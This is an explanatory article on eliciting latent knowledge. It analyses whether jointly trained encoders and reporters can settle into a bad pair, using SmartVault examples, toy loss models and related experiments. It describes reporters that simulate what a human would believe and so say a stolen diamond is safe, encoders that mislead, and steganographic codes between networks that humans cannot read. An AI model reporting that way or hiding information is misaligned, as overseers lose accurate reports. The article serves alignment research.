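# Bad equilibria in the joint training of encoders and reporters for eliciting latent knowledge

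## What are the encoder and the reporter, and what is each meant to learn?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. During training, people can grade an answer only when they already know the right one, so a model that learns to say what a person would say can get the same perfect score as a model that says what it knows.

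Some proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge use two learned parts. An encoder maps the model's internal state into a form that humans understand, such as the beliefs of a simulated person. A reporter reads that form and answers questions from it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, described a scheme of this kind in February 2022 and noted that if both parts learn at the same time, a bad encoder could produce a bad reporter, which could then keep the encoder bad. How likely this is depends on the details of the design.

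### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem through a story about an AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and actuators protect a diamond. The system's core is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. The system uses the predictor to evaluate many sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage.

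Suppose a thief steals the diamond and leaves a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it on its pedestal. A predictor that forecasts this footage correctly must represent the screen somewhere in its internal state, because the screen is the reason a diamond appears in the forecast. In this sense, the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and the model predicts well because of that tracking.

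The obvious remedy is to ask the model. In the simplest version, developers add a reporter to a trained predictor. The reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers. Because they have to be sure the answers are correct, they use only easy episodes, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering with the camera is crude enough for everyone to see.

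Training then works as it does for other neural networks. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by small amounts, each in the direction that reduces the loss.

To work out what the reporter would learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Some variables are as broad as whether the diamond is in the room, and others are as fine as the voltage on a wire. Fixing the observed variables yields probabilities for all the others. The researchers concede that no real model is this tidy, but they want a method that works however the predictor makes inferences, and a Bayes net is one way it might.

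One possible result is the direct translator, a reporter that answers questions using the predictor's latent knowledge. The human's net may have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points, works out which of the human's values fits, and answers from that. It translates from the predictor's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world, into the human's.

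Another possible result is the human simulator. The only parts of the predictor's state it uses are the first part of the video, the actions and the forecast of the second part. From these it works out what a person would believe after watching, and gives that as the answer.

| Episode | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theft fails in plain view | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Yes |
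| Crude tampering, visible on camera | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Yes |
| Tampering that leaves no trace on camera | Diamond is there | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | No |

The two reporters disagree only in the last row, and no episode of that kind can enter the training set, because nobody could label it correctly. They give the same answers on everything else, so they have the same loss, and it is unclear which one gradient descent would find. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

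One way to break the tie is regularisation, which adds to the loss a penalty on some property of the network, such as its complexity or computing time. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, for a big enough predictor, a complexity penalty selects the wrong reporter, because the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person reasons, but the size of that model is fixed. The direct translator needs only a dictionary between two nets, but this dictionary can grow as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, and eventually exceed the human model in complexity.

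### Turner's scheme

Turner (2022), in *ELK Proposal: Thinking Via A Human Imitator*, proposes a design intended to make direct translation "instrumentally required for minimizing predictive training loss", so that the prediction task itself would create pressure towards honest translation. The post reports no experiments.

The new component is the human imitator, a model of how the human who labels the training data reasons. It is frozen, so gradient descent does not update its parameters. Turner assumes, as simplifications, that the imitation is perfect and that both the AI and the human use Bayes nets. The scheme seems to need only that "amount of time thinking" be a sensible setting for both the AI and the human.

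Suppose the whole system has *n* steps of computation before it must make a forecast, and a proportion *p* of those steps must take place in the human imitator. An episode then runs as follows.

1. The predictor receives the first part of the video and the action sequence, and computes for *n*(1 − *p*)/2 steps.
2. The encoder maps the predictor's state onto the human imitator, filling in what the simulated person believes.
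3. The imitator continues the reasoning from those beliefs, as the person would, for *pn* steps.
4. The decoder maps the imitator's new state back into a form that the predictor can use. The predictor has kept its own state in the meantime.
5. The predictor computes for the remaining *n*(1 − *p*)/2 steps and outputs its forecast of the second part of the video.
6. The encoder maps the predictor's final state onto the imitator once more, and the reporter answers questions from the beliefs it finds there.

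With *p* = 1/3, the predictor, the imitator and the predictor again each get a third of the time.

Every training example contains both parts of a video, the actions, a question and the human's answer. Two losses apply to it. The prediction loss measures how far the forecast is from the real second part of the video, and the question-answering loss measures how far the reporter's answer is from the human's. A simple way to combine them would be

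*L* = *L*<sub>prediction</sub> + *λ* · *L*<sub>answers</sub>,

where *λ* sets how much the answers count. Turner fixes no such weight, and notes that the balance between the two losses might change the analysis.

Joint training updates all the learned parts together in one run, whereas the earlier baseline finished training the predictor before adding a reporter. The two losses do not affect all the parts equally, because different outputs depend on different parts.

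| Part | Status | Reads | Produces | Losses that shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Learned | Video, actions, the decoder's output | Internal state and forecast | Both |
| Encoder | Learned | The predictor's state | Beliefs in the human imitator | Both |
| Human imitator | Frozen | Those beliefs | Further beliefs | None |
| Decoder | Learned | The imitator's state after its reasoning | Input for the predictor | Both |
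| Reporter | Learned | A question and the imitator's beliefs | An answer | Question answering only |

The reporter's answers have no effect on the forecast, so the reporter learns from human answers alone. The encoder runs at two points in the episode, using the same parameters both times. Its midway output affects how well the system predicts, and its final output affects how well the reporter answers.

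In Turner's post, the intended encoder, also called "faithful", learns a mapping from the AI's ontology to the human's that is so good that whatever the predictor represents as true about the diamond ends up among the simulated person's beliefs. The mapping should work in unfamiliar episodes as well as in those that resemble the training data. The intended decoder uses the imitator's work efficiently. The reporter is meant to learn only the human query function, the step by which a person who already has a view of the situation picks out the relevant beliefs and turns them into an answer. For example, when asked whether anyone opened the door, the reporter should look up what the simulated person believes about the door.

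A reader of the post asked how an encoder differs from a reporter that reports on the whole state, and why the old problem would not reappear inside the encoder. It can reappear, because an encoder can compute what a human would believe from the footage and write that into the imitator, which makes the encoder a human simulator. But the reporter now reads a human-sized model whose size stays constant however large the predictor grows, so a penalty on the reporter's complexity avoids the problem of the growing dictionary. The encoder, which now does the hard translation, is also trained on the prediction loss, which needs no human judgement because the camera supplies the correct footage. The hope is that an encoder which passes on only what a human could have inferred anyway gets no useful work out of the imitator and wastes the steps spent there. Turner's own post gives a counterexample,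 an encoder that is useful for prediction without being faithful.

The decoder matters for the same reason. It isn't used to answer questions after training, but without a competent decoder, the imitator's work would never improve a forecast, and training would do little to reward the encoder for accuracy.

Turner later adds randomness to the schedule. With a fixed hand-off, an encoder could behave well midway, where prediction depends on it, and switch to simulating a human when it detects that the predictor has finished. So during training, both *p* and the moment of the hand-off vary, with *p* sometimes exactly 0 or 1, and the imitator runs for some steps before the reporter reads it. This should prevent the encoder from detecting how its output will be used. It also allows *p* to be 0 in deployment, so that the predictor does all the forecasting and the encoder and reporter run only at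 the end.

### One episode through the intended network

In the example of the thief with the screen, suppose that training has gone as Turner hopes, and that *n* is 30 and *p* is 1/3. The predictor processes the early footage and the actions for ten steps, after which its state represents a flat object a few centimetres from the lens and air at the coordinates of the pedestal.

The encoder turns this into beliefs a person could hold, namely that there is a screen in front of the camera and the diamond is in the thief's bag. The imitator then reasons for ten steps as a person would, and concludes that someone who has gone to this much trouble will probably leave the screen up and get out quickly. The decoder passes this conclusion back to the predictor, which no longer has to work out the thief's next move by itself and can use its last ten steps for the details of the picture. It correctly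 forecasts footage of a diamond undisturbed on its pedestal.

Then the encoder runs again, and the simulated person now believes that the diamond has left the building. When someone asks whether it is still on the pedestal, the reporter looks up that belief and answers no, although a person who saw only the footage would have said yes.

The last step is different if the encoder is a human simulator. The simulated person believes what the footage suggests, so the reporter reports that the diamond is safe, even if it is doing its own job perfectly.

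### Related proposals from the same months

Others besides Turner were trying to route an AI's thinking through human concepts. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) had offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies submitted before 15 February, a week before Turner's post. The center, which had also published the vault report, received 197 proposals.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a strategy, "train the predictor to use the human model as a subroutine", that closely matches Turner's. The predictor runs until it reaches a state *S*. A translation step turns *S* into a state *S′* of the human model, another AI continues the inference from *S′*, and the result is translated back for the predictor. The center calls the part that translates in both directions the "reporter", while Turner's scheme splits that work between the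 encoder and the decoder. The center also allows the inference in the human's model to be of superhuman quality. It objected that a predictor might use this inference more effectively by feeding it an invented situation than by giving it the real one.

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won a prize in a related category, for reporters that are useful to another AI. In their system, one network takes in the observations and answers questions about them, and a second network must forecast the rest of the video from those answers alone. The first network also trains on answers written by humans, to keep its answers close to ordinary language. If the first network merely simulated a human, it would lose information that the second network needs, and its forecasts would be worse wherever good prediction takes more than human understanding.

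That interface is a true bottleneck, unlike Turner's imitator. The predictor in Turner's scheme keeps its own state throughout, so it can ignore the decoder's output and lose only some computation steps. A commenter on Turner's post described the simulated human as extra computing resources that the most effective AIs should use. The pressure on Turner's encoder is therefore weaker, because a poor translation wastes some computing time, whereas in the bottleneck design it deprives the second network of its information.

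Hoagy Cunningham, a winner in the same category, proposed an AI that, while simulating the future internally, must periodically convert its state into notes, in text or another medium that people understand, and then back. Before each note is converted back, a separate model rewrites it, changing its form but keeping its meaning. This is meant to prevent steganography, the hiding of information in seemingly innocent choices such as phrasing. The Alignment Research Center regarded steganography as the main weakness of the category, because two networks trained together can develop a code that humans don't read. Even if the phrasing were controlled, the networks could hide information in details that the observations leave open, such as whether tampering is occurring. Cunningham also suggested having one AI read notes written by a separately trained AI. Both would be able to interpret the ordinary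 meaning, but neither could decode the other's private code, at least until it had learned it.

### The worry about a bad pair

Turner's argument that the reporter will turn out well starts by assuming a faithful encoder. Turner lists the opposite case among the issues that still need clarity. If the encoder is already unfaithful, the intended reporter may get training questions wrong because it looks up wrong beliefs. That might push the reporter towards simulating a human, despite regularisation. "Since the encoder is bad, the reporter is bad," Turner writes, and "since the reporter is bad, the encoder stays bad." Turner then asks, "Is this a plausible local minimum?" At a local minimum, every small change to the parameters raises the loss, so gradient descent, which moves only by small changes, can get stuck there even though a better setting exists elsewhere. Turner doesn't answer the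 question, adding only that the system would first have to learn a bad encoder.

In a footnote to the earlier argument, Turner writes that even if a faithful encoder does guarantee a good reporter, one would still have to ask "whether the two components can be jointly learned", or else whether training could produce the intended encoder first and the reporter afterwards. Turner sets both questions aside there.

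## How does what one part learns depend on the other?

Turner assumes a faithful encoder and argues that training will produce the right reporter. The argument starts from how people produce the training answers. A person watches the whole video, forms a view of what happened, and then applies the query function. Only this last step depends on the question.

### With a faithful encoder

In an example from *ELK Proposal*, the actions open a trapdoor and the video shows someone falling into it. The person who labels the episode knows both facts. A predictor that correctly forecasts the fall also represents both facts, and a faithful encoder turns them into beliefs of the simulated person. The simulated person and the labeller are therefore in almost the same state of mind. The reporter only has to find the beliefs about the trapdoor and turn them into an answer. Turner hopes this is a simple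 "blank" for training to fill in.

The reporter could also get the training answers right in a more roundabout way. It could recover the footage and the actions from the simulated person's beliefs, ignore the rest, and use its own model of human reasoning to infer what a viewer would conclude. Turner calls this "rather ridiculous", since the conclusions are already available, and expects a penalty on complexity or computing time to prevent it.

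Some invented numbers make the comparison concrete. Suppose that training the reporter minimises

score = error rate + 0.01 × complexity,

and that reading off beliefs has a complexity of 1, while simulating a human has a complexity of 10. With a faithful encoder, both reporters answer every training question correctly. Reading scores 0.01 and simulating scores 0.10, so reading wins.

### What the argument assumes

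Reading has to stay simple as the predictor grows, and here its complexity stays at 1 because the human imitator has a fixed size. In the original vault setup, the reporter's dictionary might reach a complexity of 50. An honest reporter would then score 0.50, less than the human simulator, even if it made no mistakes. But the fixed size helps only if the complexity penalty applies to the reporter alone. A penalty on the whole network would also count the encoder's growing dictionary, and with a large enough predictor, simulation would again score better, this time inside the encoder.

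The labellers also have to understand the training episodes. Turner notes that the simulated person may know some translated details that the labeller doesn't. This is usually harmless, but it causes errors if an episode with invisible tampering gets into the training set. The labeller writes that the diamond is safe, while the simulated person, supplied by a faithful encoder, believes that it is gone. The reading reporter then gives a true answer that counts as an error. In the example, simulating becomes the better choice once such errors occur in more than 9% of episodes. Uncertain forecasts matter less because both kinds of reporter work from the same prediction, even though the labeller has seen how the video ends and the network has only predicted it.

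Finally, simulating has to take clearly more computation than reading, and it is hard to say how much more it takes. Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing the original reporter for computing time. A human simulator has to run inference through the human's whole net to answer even one question, whereas an honest reporter might look the answer up. They noted that the difference could be small if the training episodes require only easy inferences, and left open whether a clever dataset could make it large enough. It is similarly unclear whether the difference would be large enough for Turner's reporter.

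A forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, gives another reason to expect a smaller gap. It treats the human simulator as one of a wider class of reporters that do their own reasoning instead of using the predictor's knowledge. Any reporter in this class that answers the training questions could take the simulator's place. A reporter for the vault might need only a rough understanding of thieves, cameras and diamonds, far less than a whole human mind. If that understanding had a complexity of 3, reading would have an advantage of only 0.02.

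### With an unfaithful encoder

Now suppose the encoder gives the simulated person false beliefs, and 30% of the answers read from them are wrong. Reading then scores 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31. A simulating reporter uses only the footage and the actions, so it still scores 0.10 as long as it can recover both from the encoder's output.

| | Reading reporter | Simulating reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful encoder | 0.01 | 0.10 |
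| Unfaithful encoder, 30% of read-off answers wrong | 0.31 | 0.10 |

So the penalty keeps the reporter reading when the encoder is good, but not when it is bad. Reading scores better than simulating as long as its error rate is below the difference between the two penalties, here 0.09. A heavier penalty raises this limit. With a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.01, reading scores 0.34 and simulating 0.40, so the reporter keeps reading despite the errors. But the penalty can also be too heavy. At a weight of 0.5, even reading from a perfect encoder scores 0.50, and a reporter of no complexity that always answers "yes, the diamond is there" would beat it if it was wrong 40% of the time.

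These scores compare finished reporters, but gradient descent has to build a simulation in small steps, and a partial simulation may be no better than none. The encoder improves at the same time, and if its error rate falls below 9% before the reporter has learned to simulate, simulating loses its advantage. The order in which the two parts improve may therefore matter as much as the final scores.

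Turner suspects that an unfaithful encoding can pass the training questions only with a reporter other than the intended one. This is true of an encoder that gets checkable facts wrong, but an encoder can also be unfaithful by simulating a human who has exactly the beliefs a viewer would have. These beliefs agree with the label in every correctly labelled training episode, so the intended reporter scores 0.01. The imitator could even make this simulation easy, because during training it runs for some steps before the reporter reads it. The encoder might pass on little more than the footage, and the imitator would then reach a viewer's conclusions.

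The Alignment Research Center raised a similar problem with contest entries that compress the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. The compressor can compute what a person would believe and store only that, which saves space by discarding everything in the state that means nothing to people. The center wasn't sure this was computationally feasible, and expected that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and simulate a human in others.

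The feedback loop from encoder to reporter therefore starts only where the encoder misrepresents things that people can check. If the encoder is a mixture of this kind, the loop might run for some questions and not for others. For example, the reporter could read off whether the door is open but simulate a viewer's opinion about the diamond. An encoder that fails only when the camera is fooled produces wrong answers in deployment without the loop, even though the reporter works as intended.

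### Do trained readers answer for themselves?

Nobody has measured this in Turner's scheme, but experiments with language models have measured something similar. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied "verbalisers", language models that receive a target model's activations (the numbers inside it while it processes a text) and answer questions about them. The paper tested whether the information in the answers came from the target or from the verbaliser.

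A verbaliser trained to answer from activations was right 64% of the time on average across six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency. The same underlying model, given the original text and no activations, also scored 64%. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for the verbaliser, but only 58% on athletes' positions, compared with 66%. This is the roundabout route in Turner's argument, recovering the observations and then reasoning about them afresh. It can work about as well as the verbaliser, though the results don't prove that the verbaliser uses it.

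In a further test, Li and colleagues taught only the target facts about invented people, by training it on their biographies. When a person's attributes fitted the associations of the name, the verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes, and it scored zero on every question about people with fantasy names and attributes. When the verbaliser was given activations from the target trained on shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. When the verbaliser had learned about the fantasy people and the target hadn't, the verbaliser still gave correct answers 12% to 45% of the time, so it was reporting knowledge that the target lacked.

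The activations may partly explain this. In a larger version of the fantasy dataset, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations got only 18% to 38% right, so the facts may have been hard for any reader to find there. That fits the second row of the table above, where a reader that can't get the answer from what it receives relies on what it can infer without it.

The analogy with Turner's scheme is partial because the target wasn't learning alongside the verbaliser, no encoder had put the activations into human terms, and no penalty discouraged the verbaliser from using its own knowledge. But it is still relevant to the argument about penalties, since a reporter built from a language model already contains much human reasoning before training starts. If the penalty counts only what training adds, simulating might carry a penalty of 2 instead of 10, and an error rate just above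 1% would be enough to make simulating the better choice.

Readers don't always fall back in this way. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the usual objection to reading activations in natural language is that the reader may merely be rewriting the text, which it calls "text inversion". One of its tests used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A reader trained on the models before this fine-tuning, and not trained further, stated the word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. Copying the text can't explain this, although guessing from the hints might explain part of it.

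### What the answers teach the encoder

The other half of Turner's loop runs from the reporter back to the encoder. Call the simulated person's beliefs *b*, the reporter's answer *R*, and the encoder's parameters *E*. Leaving out the steps in which the imitator reasons, the chain rule gives the effect of the question-answering loss on the encoder:

∂*L*<sub>answers</sub>/∂*E* = (∂*L*<sub>answers</sub>/∂*R*) · (∂*R*/∂*b*) · (∂*b*/∂*E*).

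The right-hand side multiplies how much the loss depends on the answer, how much the answer depends on the beliefs, and how much the beliefs depend on the encoder. If any of these is zero, the human answers don't change the encoder.

In an episode with crude tampering, where the diamond is labeled as gone but the simulated person believes it is there, a reading reporter answers wrongly. Gradient descent can reduce the error by correcting the belief, which improves the encoder, or by making the reporter depend less on that belief, which moves it away from the intended reporter. Joint training does some of both. But every step that makes the reporter less dependent on the belief also shrinks the middle factor, and with it the next correction to the encoder, so a bad reporter could keep the encoder bad. Conversely, as the belief becomes more accurate, the reporter learns to rely on it more,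 and any remaining errors produce larger corrections.

Training through even a perfect reading reporter only pushes the encoder to match the labels. It corrects the encoder's false beliefs about things that people can check, but the corrections stop once the answers match the labels, whether the encoder has become faithful or has learned to simulate a human.

With a simulating reporter, the corrections never concern the belief about the diamond, because the answer doesn't depend on it. While the reporter still makes mistakes, the loss can push the encoder to pass on the footage more clearly. That push also ends once all the answers are correct, and the simulated person can still believe anything about the diamond.

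The question-answering loss can still penalize corrections to the encoder. Suppose that early in training the encoder happens to record a covered camera lens as a belief that the door is open. The reporter learns to use "the door is open" as a sign of tampering. If the encoder later corrects the door belief, the reporter loses that sign, its answers get worse, and gradient descent pushes the encoder back towards the false belief. The correction would lower the loss only if the reporter changed too.

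In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this sort in a small synthetic setting. One model described the internal state of the model under study in words, a second rebuilt the state from the description, and the two trained together. Dingeto generated the texts from templates, so the correct value of every detail was known, and then changed one detail of a description at a time to see which ones the rebuilding depended on. In all five standard runs, it depended on some false wording. One such code used a detail that the model under study had not yet read, so any description of it could only be a guess. When Dingeto replaced the second model with one trained separately, the share of coded details that affected the rebuilding fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true details kept their effect.

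Dingeto's experiment shows how two parts can come to depend on a false code, but its second model is a decoder and it used no human answers, so it doesn't show that a reporter would come to depend on one too. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) report a milder case with a reporter in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. They trained an encoder that reduces a language model's activations to a short list of concepts, together with a second model that answers questions from the list. In one episode, a system message implied that the user was male, and the question was which gender the language model had assumed. The relevant concepts on the list included ones that an automatic labelling system had described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reporter trained with this encoder can learn that these concepts indicate a man, but a person reading the list would have to guess.

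Huang and colleagues observe that joint training makes the concepts legible to whatever model reads them. When they instead trained the encoder separately and then froze it, the answers were much poorer. Their procedure trains both parts together to predict text, then freezes the encoder while the reporter learns to answer questions. During that second stage, the reporter can't make the encoder worse or better.

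Training can fail to move away from an unfaithful encoder without actively favouring one. Once a simulating reporter answers perfectly, the question-answering loss is equally low for every encoder that keeps the footage readable in the same code, including a faithful one. In the table of scores, replacing only the unfaithful encoder with a faithful one leaves the score at 0.10, and the reporter can then switch from simulating to reading and reach 0.01. Replacing only the reporter raises the score to 0.31. Whether gradient descent gets stuck here depends on how the score changes when both change slightly at once. Training would push the encoder towards unfaithfulness only for some other reason, such as wrong labels or a prediction loss that falls when the encoder misleads the simulated person in a useful way.

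The prediction loss acts on the encoder in all four combinations below. The "Camera fooled" column gives the reporter's answer when the thief has taken the diamond but the footage still shows it in place.

| Encoder | Reporter | Training answers | Camera fooled | Losses that still push on the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Reading | Right | "Gone" (right) | Prediction; question answering corrects any remaining slips |
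| Faithful | Simulating | Right | "There" (wrong), although the simulated person believes it is gone | Prediction; question answering only opposes changes that upset the reporter's code |
| Unfaithful | Reading | Wrong where the encoder misstates checkable facts, otherwise right | Repeats the encoder's belief; "there" (wrong) if the encoder simulates a human | Both while training answers are wrong, then prediction alone |
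| Unfaithful | Simulating | Right | "There" (wrong) | Prediction; question answering only opposes changes that upset the reporter's code |

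## Is a bad pair a local minimum, a saddle point or an equally good solution?

The unfaithful encoder and simulating reporter in the earlier table of scores form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing alone. But gradient descent changes both in the same step, so whether training gets stuck depends on how small joint changes affect the loss.

A bad pair is at a local minimum if no small joint change to the encoder and reporter lowers the training loss. At a saddle point, some small joint change does lower the loss, but the slope is zero, so training that started exactly there would stay there. The bad pair may also have the same training loss as the good pair and differ from it only on new cases. Turner asked only about a local minimum, but the remedy depends on which of these three possibilities applies.

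| The bad pair is | Small joint changes | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A saddle point | At least one lowers the loss | More training time, some noise, or a start further away |
| A local minimum | All of them raise the loss | A different start, or a different loss for a while |
| An equally good solution | None leads to a lower loss than the good pair's | Data or a penalty that separates the two pairs |

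Some invented models illustrate the differences. They represent each part with only one or two numbers, so they can show what is possible but not what Turner's scheme would do.

### Two parts that ignore each other

Let a fact be +1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it is gone. The encoder multiplies the fact by a number *e* and writes down the result, and the reporter multiplies what it reads by *r*. The answer is *er* times the fact, so its squared error is

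*L* = (1 − *er*)².

With *e* = *r* = 1, every answer is right and the loss is 0. With *e* = *r* = 0, the encoder writes nothing, the reporter ignores its input, and the loss is 1. Changing either one alone has no effect, because it is multiplied by the other, which is still zero. But raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.98, so the zero pair is a saddle point.

Gradient descent can be slow to leave a saddle point, because each part's slope depends on the size of the other. With a step size of 0.01, if both parts start at 0.01, they need about 200 steps to reach 0.5. If they start at 0.0001, they need about 440. The loss barely moves for most of that time, so somebody watching the curve could easily conclude that training had ended in a local minimum. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*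 that saddle points are usually a bigger obstacle than local minima in large networks, and that the plateaus around them "give the illusory impression of the existence of a local minimum".

The model above is the smallest example of a deep linear network, one whose layers only multiply and add. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved that in such networks, under some conditions on the data, all local minima are equally good and all other points of zero slope are saddle points. With one hidden layer, every saddle is strict, meaning that the loss curves downwards in some direction from it, and gradient descent from a random start almost always escapes strict saddles. With more layers, some saddles are flatter. For three parts with the loss (1 − *abc*)², raising all of them from zero to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.002, a tenth of the gain with two parts. Gradient descent can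 in principle get stuck at a flat saddle, but *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) concluded from an earlier convergence proof that sufficiently wide linear networks with a standard random start avoid them.

It is less clear how far the results for linear networks apply to ordinary, nonlinear ones. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014) compared the loss along straight lines between starting points and solutions, and found strikingly similar shapes in linear and nonlinear networks. Researchers at first hoped that every local minimum was a global one in practical networks too. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), an overview of the field, counts the linear results as early but not strong evidence for this hypothesis.

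### How a penalty creates a trap

These results are for training without regularisation, whereas Turner's argument relies on a penalty to keep the reporter simple. A common penalty is weight decay, which charges for the squared size of the parameters:

*L* = (1 − *er*)² + *k*(*e*² + *r*²).

Zero remains a saddle point as long as *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.1, the best pair has both numbers at 0.95 and a loss of 0.19. Above 1, zero becomes a local minimum, but it is also the best setting overall, because right answers reduce the error by less than they add in penalty. So two parts with this penalty never have a bad local minimum at zero. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (Ziyin, Li and Meng, 2022) proved a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer.

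A third part changes the picture:

*L* = (1 − *abc*)² + *k*(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²).

Zero is now a local minimum for any positive *k*. With *k* = 0.1, raising all three numbers from zero to 0.05 makes their product about 0.0001. The error falls by 0.00025 and the penalty rises by 0.00075, so the loss increases. The loss at zero is 1, while a much better solution, with all three numbers at 0.96, has a loss of 0.29.

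This trap is easy to avoid when the penalty is light. At *k* = 0.1, the three parts reach the good solution if they start out equal and above 0.10. At *k* = 0.3, they have to start above 0.31. When *k* is about 0.40 or higher, the zero solution is the best one available.

Turner's scheme contains a chain of this kind, since the encoder's work improves the forecast only if the decoder and the predictor also do their parts. If none of them does so yet, a penalty on all three could keep them from starting. The predictor would still forecast on its own, so the overall loss might look acceptable even though the imitator did nothing useful.

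Ziyin, Li and Meng proved that weight decay makes the trivial solution, where all weights are zero, a local minimum in linear networks with two or more hidden layers, whatever the data. When they trained small nonlinear networks from a standard random start on inputs only weakly related to the labels, the networks stayed at the trivial solution, although plain linear regression did better. In another experiment, increasing the weight decay reduced the performance of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, to that of a model that has learned nothing. They warn that applying the theory to nonlinear networks assumes that those networks behave roughly linearly near zero.

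Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, worked out exactly when such traps exist in a related linear problem. They can occur only when there are three or more factors, depending on the size of the penalties. The traps cause practical difficulty even in this simple setting. The experiments on the same problem in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) needed an exhaustive search over training settings at every penalty level.

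A pair stuck at zero would be easy to notice, since the reporter would give the same answer to every question. An unfaithful encoder is harder to detect if its reporter answers the training questions correctly.

### An encoder that reports the opposite

In the model without a penalty, *e* = *r* = −1 also has a loss of 0. The encoder writes down the opposite of each fact and the reporter reverses it again. All the answers are right, but the simulated person believes that the diamond is gone whenever it is there. Human answers can't distinguish this inverted pair from the good one, so something else has to favour the faithful encoder. Let *w* be the strength of that pressure, and add a light penalty on the reporter:

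*L* = (1 − *er*)² + *w*(1 − *e*)² + 0.1*r*².

In Turner's scheme, the pressure would have to come from the prediction task, and *w* may not be positive there. If *w* is zero, reversing both signs doesn't change the loss, so the inverted pair is an equally good solution.

With *w* = 0.05, the good pair has *e* = 1.52 and *r* = 0.63, with a loss of 0.055. This encoder points the right way but exaggerates, since that allows a smaller *r* and so a smaller penalty. The inverted pair, at *e* = −0.94 and *r* = −0.96, has a loss of 0.29. To see whether training can get from one to the other, suppose the reporter always adapts perfectly to the encoder. The best *r* for a given *e* is *e*/(*e*² + 0.1), and substituting this into the loss leaves

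0.1/(*e*² + 0.1) + *w*(1 − *e*)².

| Encoder *e* | −1.2 | −0.94 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the best reporter | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.055 |

The inverted pair is a local minimum because the loss rises on both sides of *e* = −0.94, even with the best possible reporter. At that point, the prediction pressure pushes *e* up with a force of 0.19, and the human answers push it down with the same force because the reporter now depends on the inversion. Turner described the same loop, except that here the reporter reverses the encoder's output instead of simulating a human.

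More pressure weakens the trap and eventually removes it.

| *w* | Inverted pair (*e*, *r*) | Its loss | Loss of the good pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.94, −0.96 | 0.29 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | −0.57, −1.34 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | −0.36, −1.57 | 1.36 | 0.081 |
| 1 | None | – | 0.085 |

The inverted minimum vanishes at *w* ≈ 0.875. A developer could therefore move the pair out of it by raising *w* above that value for a while, and the pair would stay out after *w* was lowered again. Training for longer at *w* = 0.05 would leave the pair in the inverted minimum.

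When *w* is below the threshold, the starting values determine which pair training reaches. With *w* = 0.05 and small starting values, training ends in the inverted pair if *e* + *r* starts below about −0.055, and otherwise in the good one. Starting both at −0.1 therefore leads to the inverted pair. If the encoder starts at −0.1 and the reporter at 0.3, the reporter's correct reading corrects the encoder before the encoder can make the reporter invert. With −0.3 and 0.1, the reporter learns to invert. If both starting values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly 35% of runs end up inverted. With a standard deviation of 0.01 almost none do, because the steady push from *w* is then larger than the initial difference.

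In *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024) proved a similar result for a single artificial neuron with one weight before it and one after it. The neuron passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Of the four combinations of starting signs, only the one with two positive weights learns the target. If the neuron has more inputs, one of the other three combinations also learns it, because the first weight can then change sign during training.

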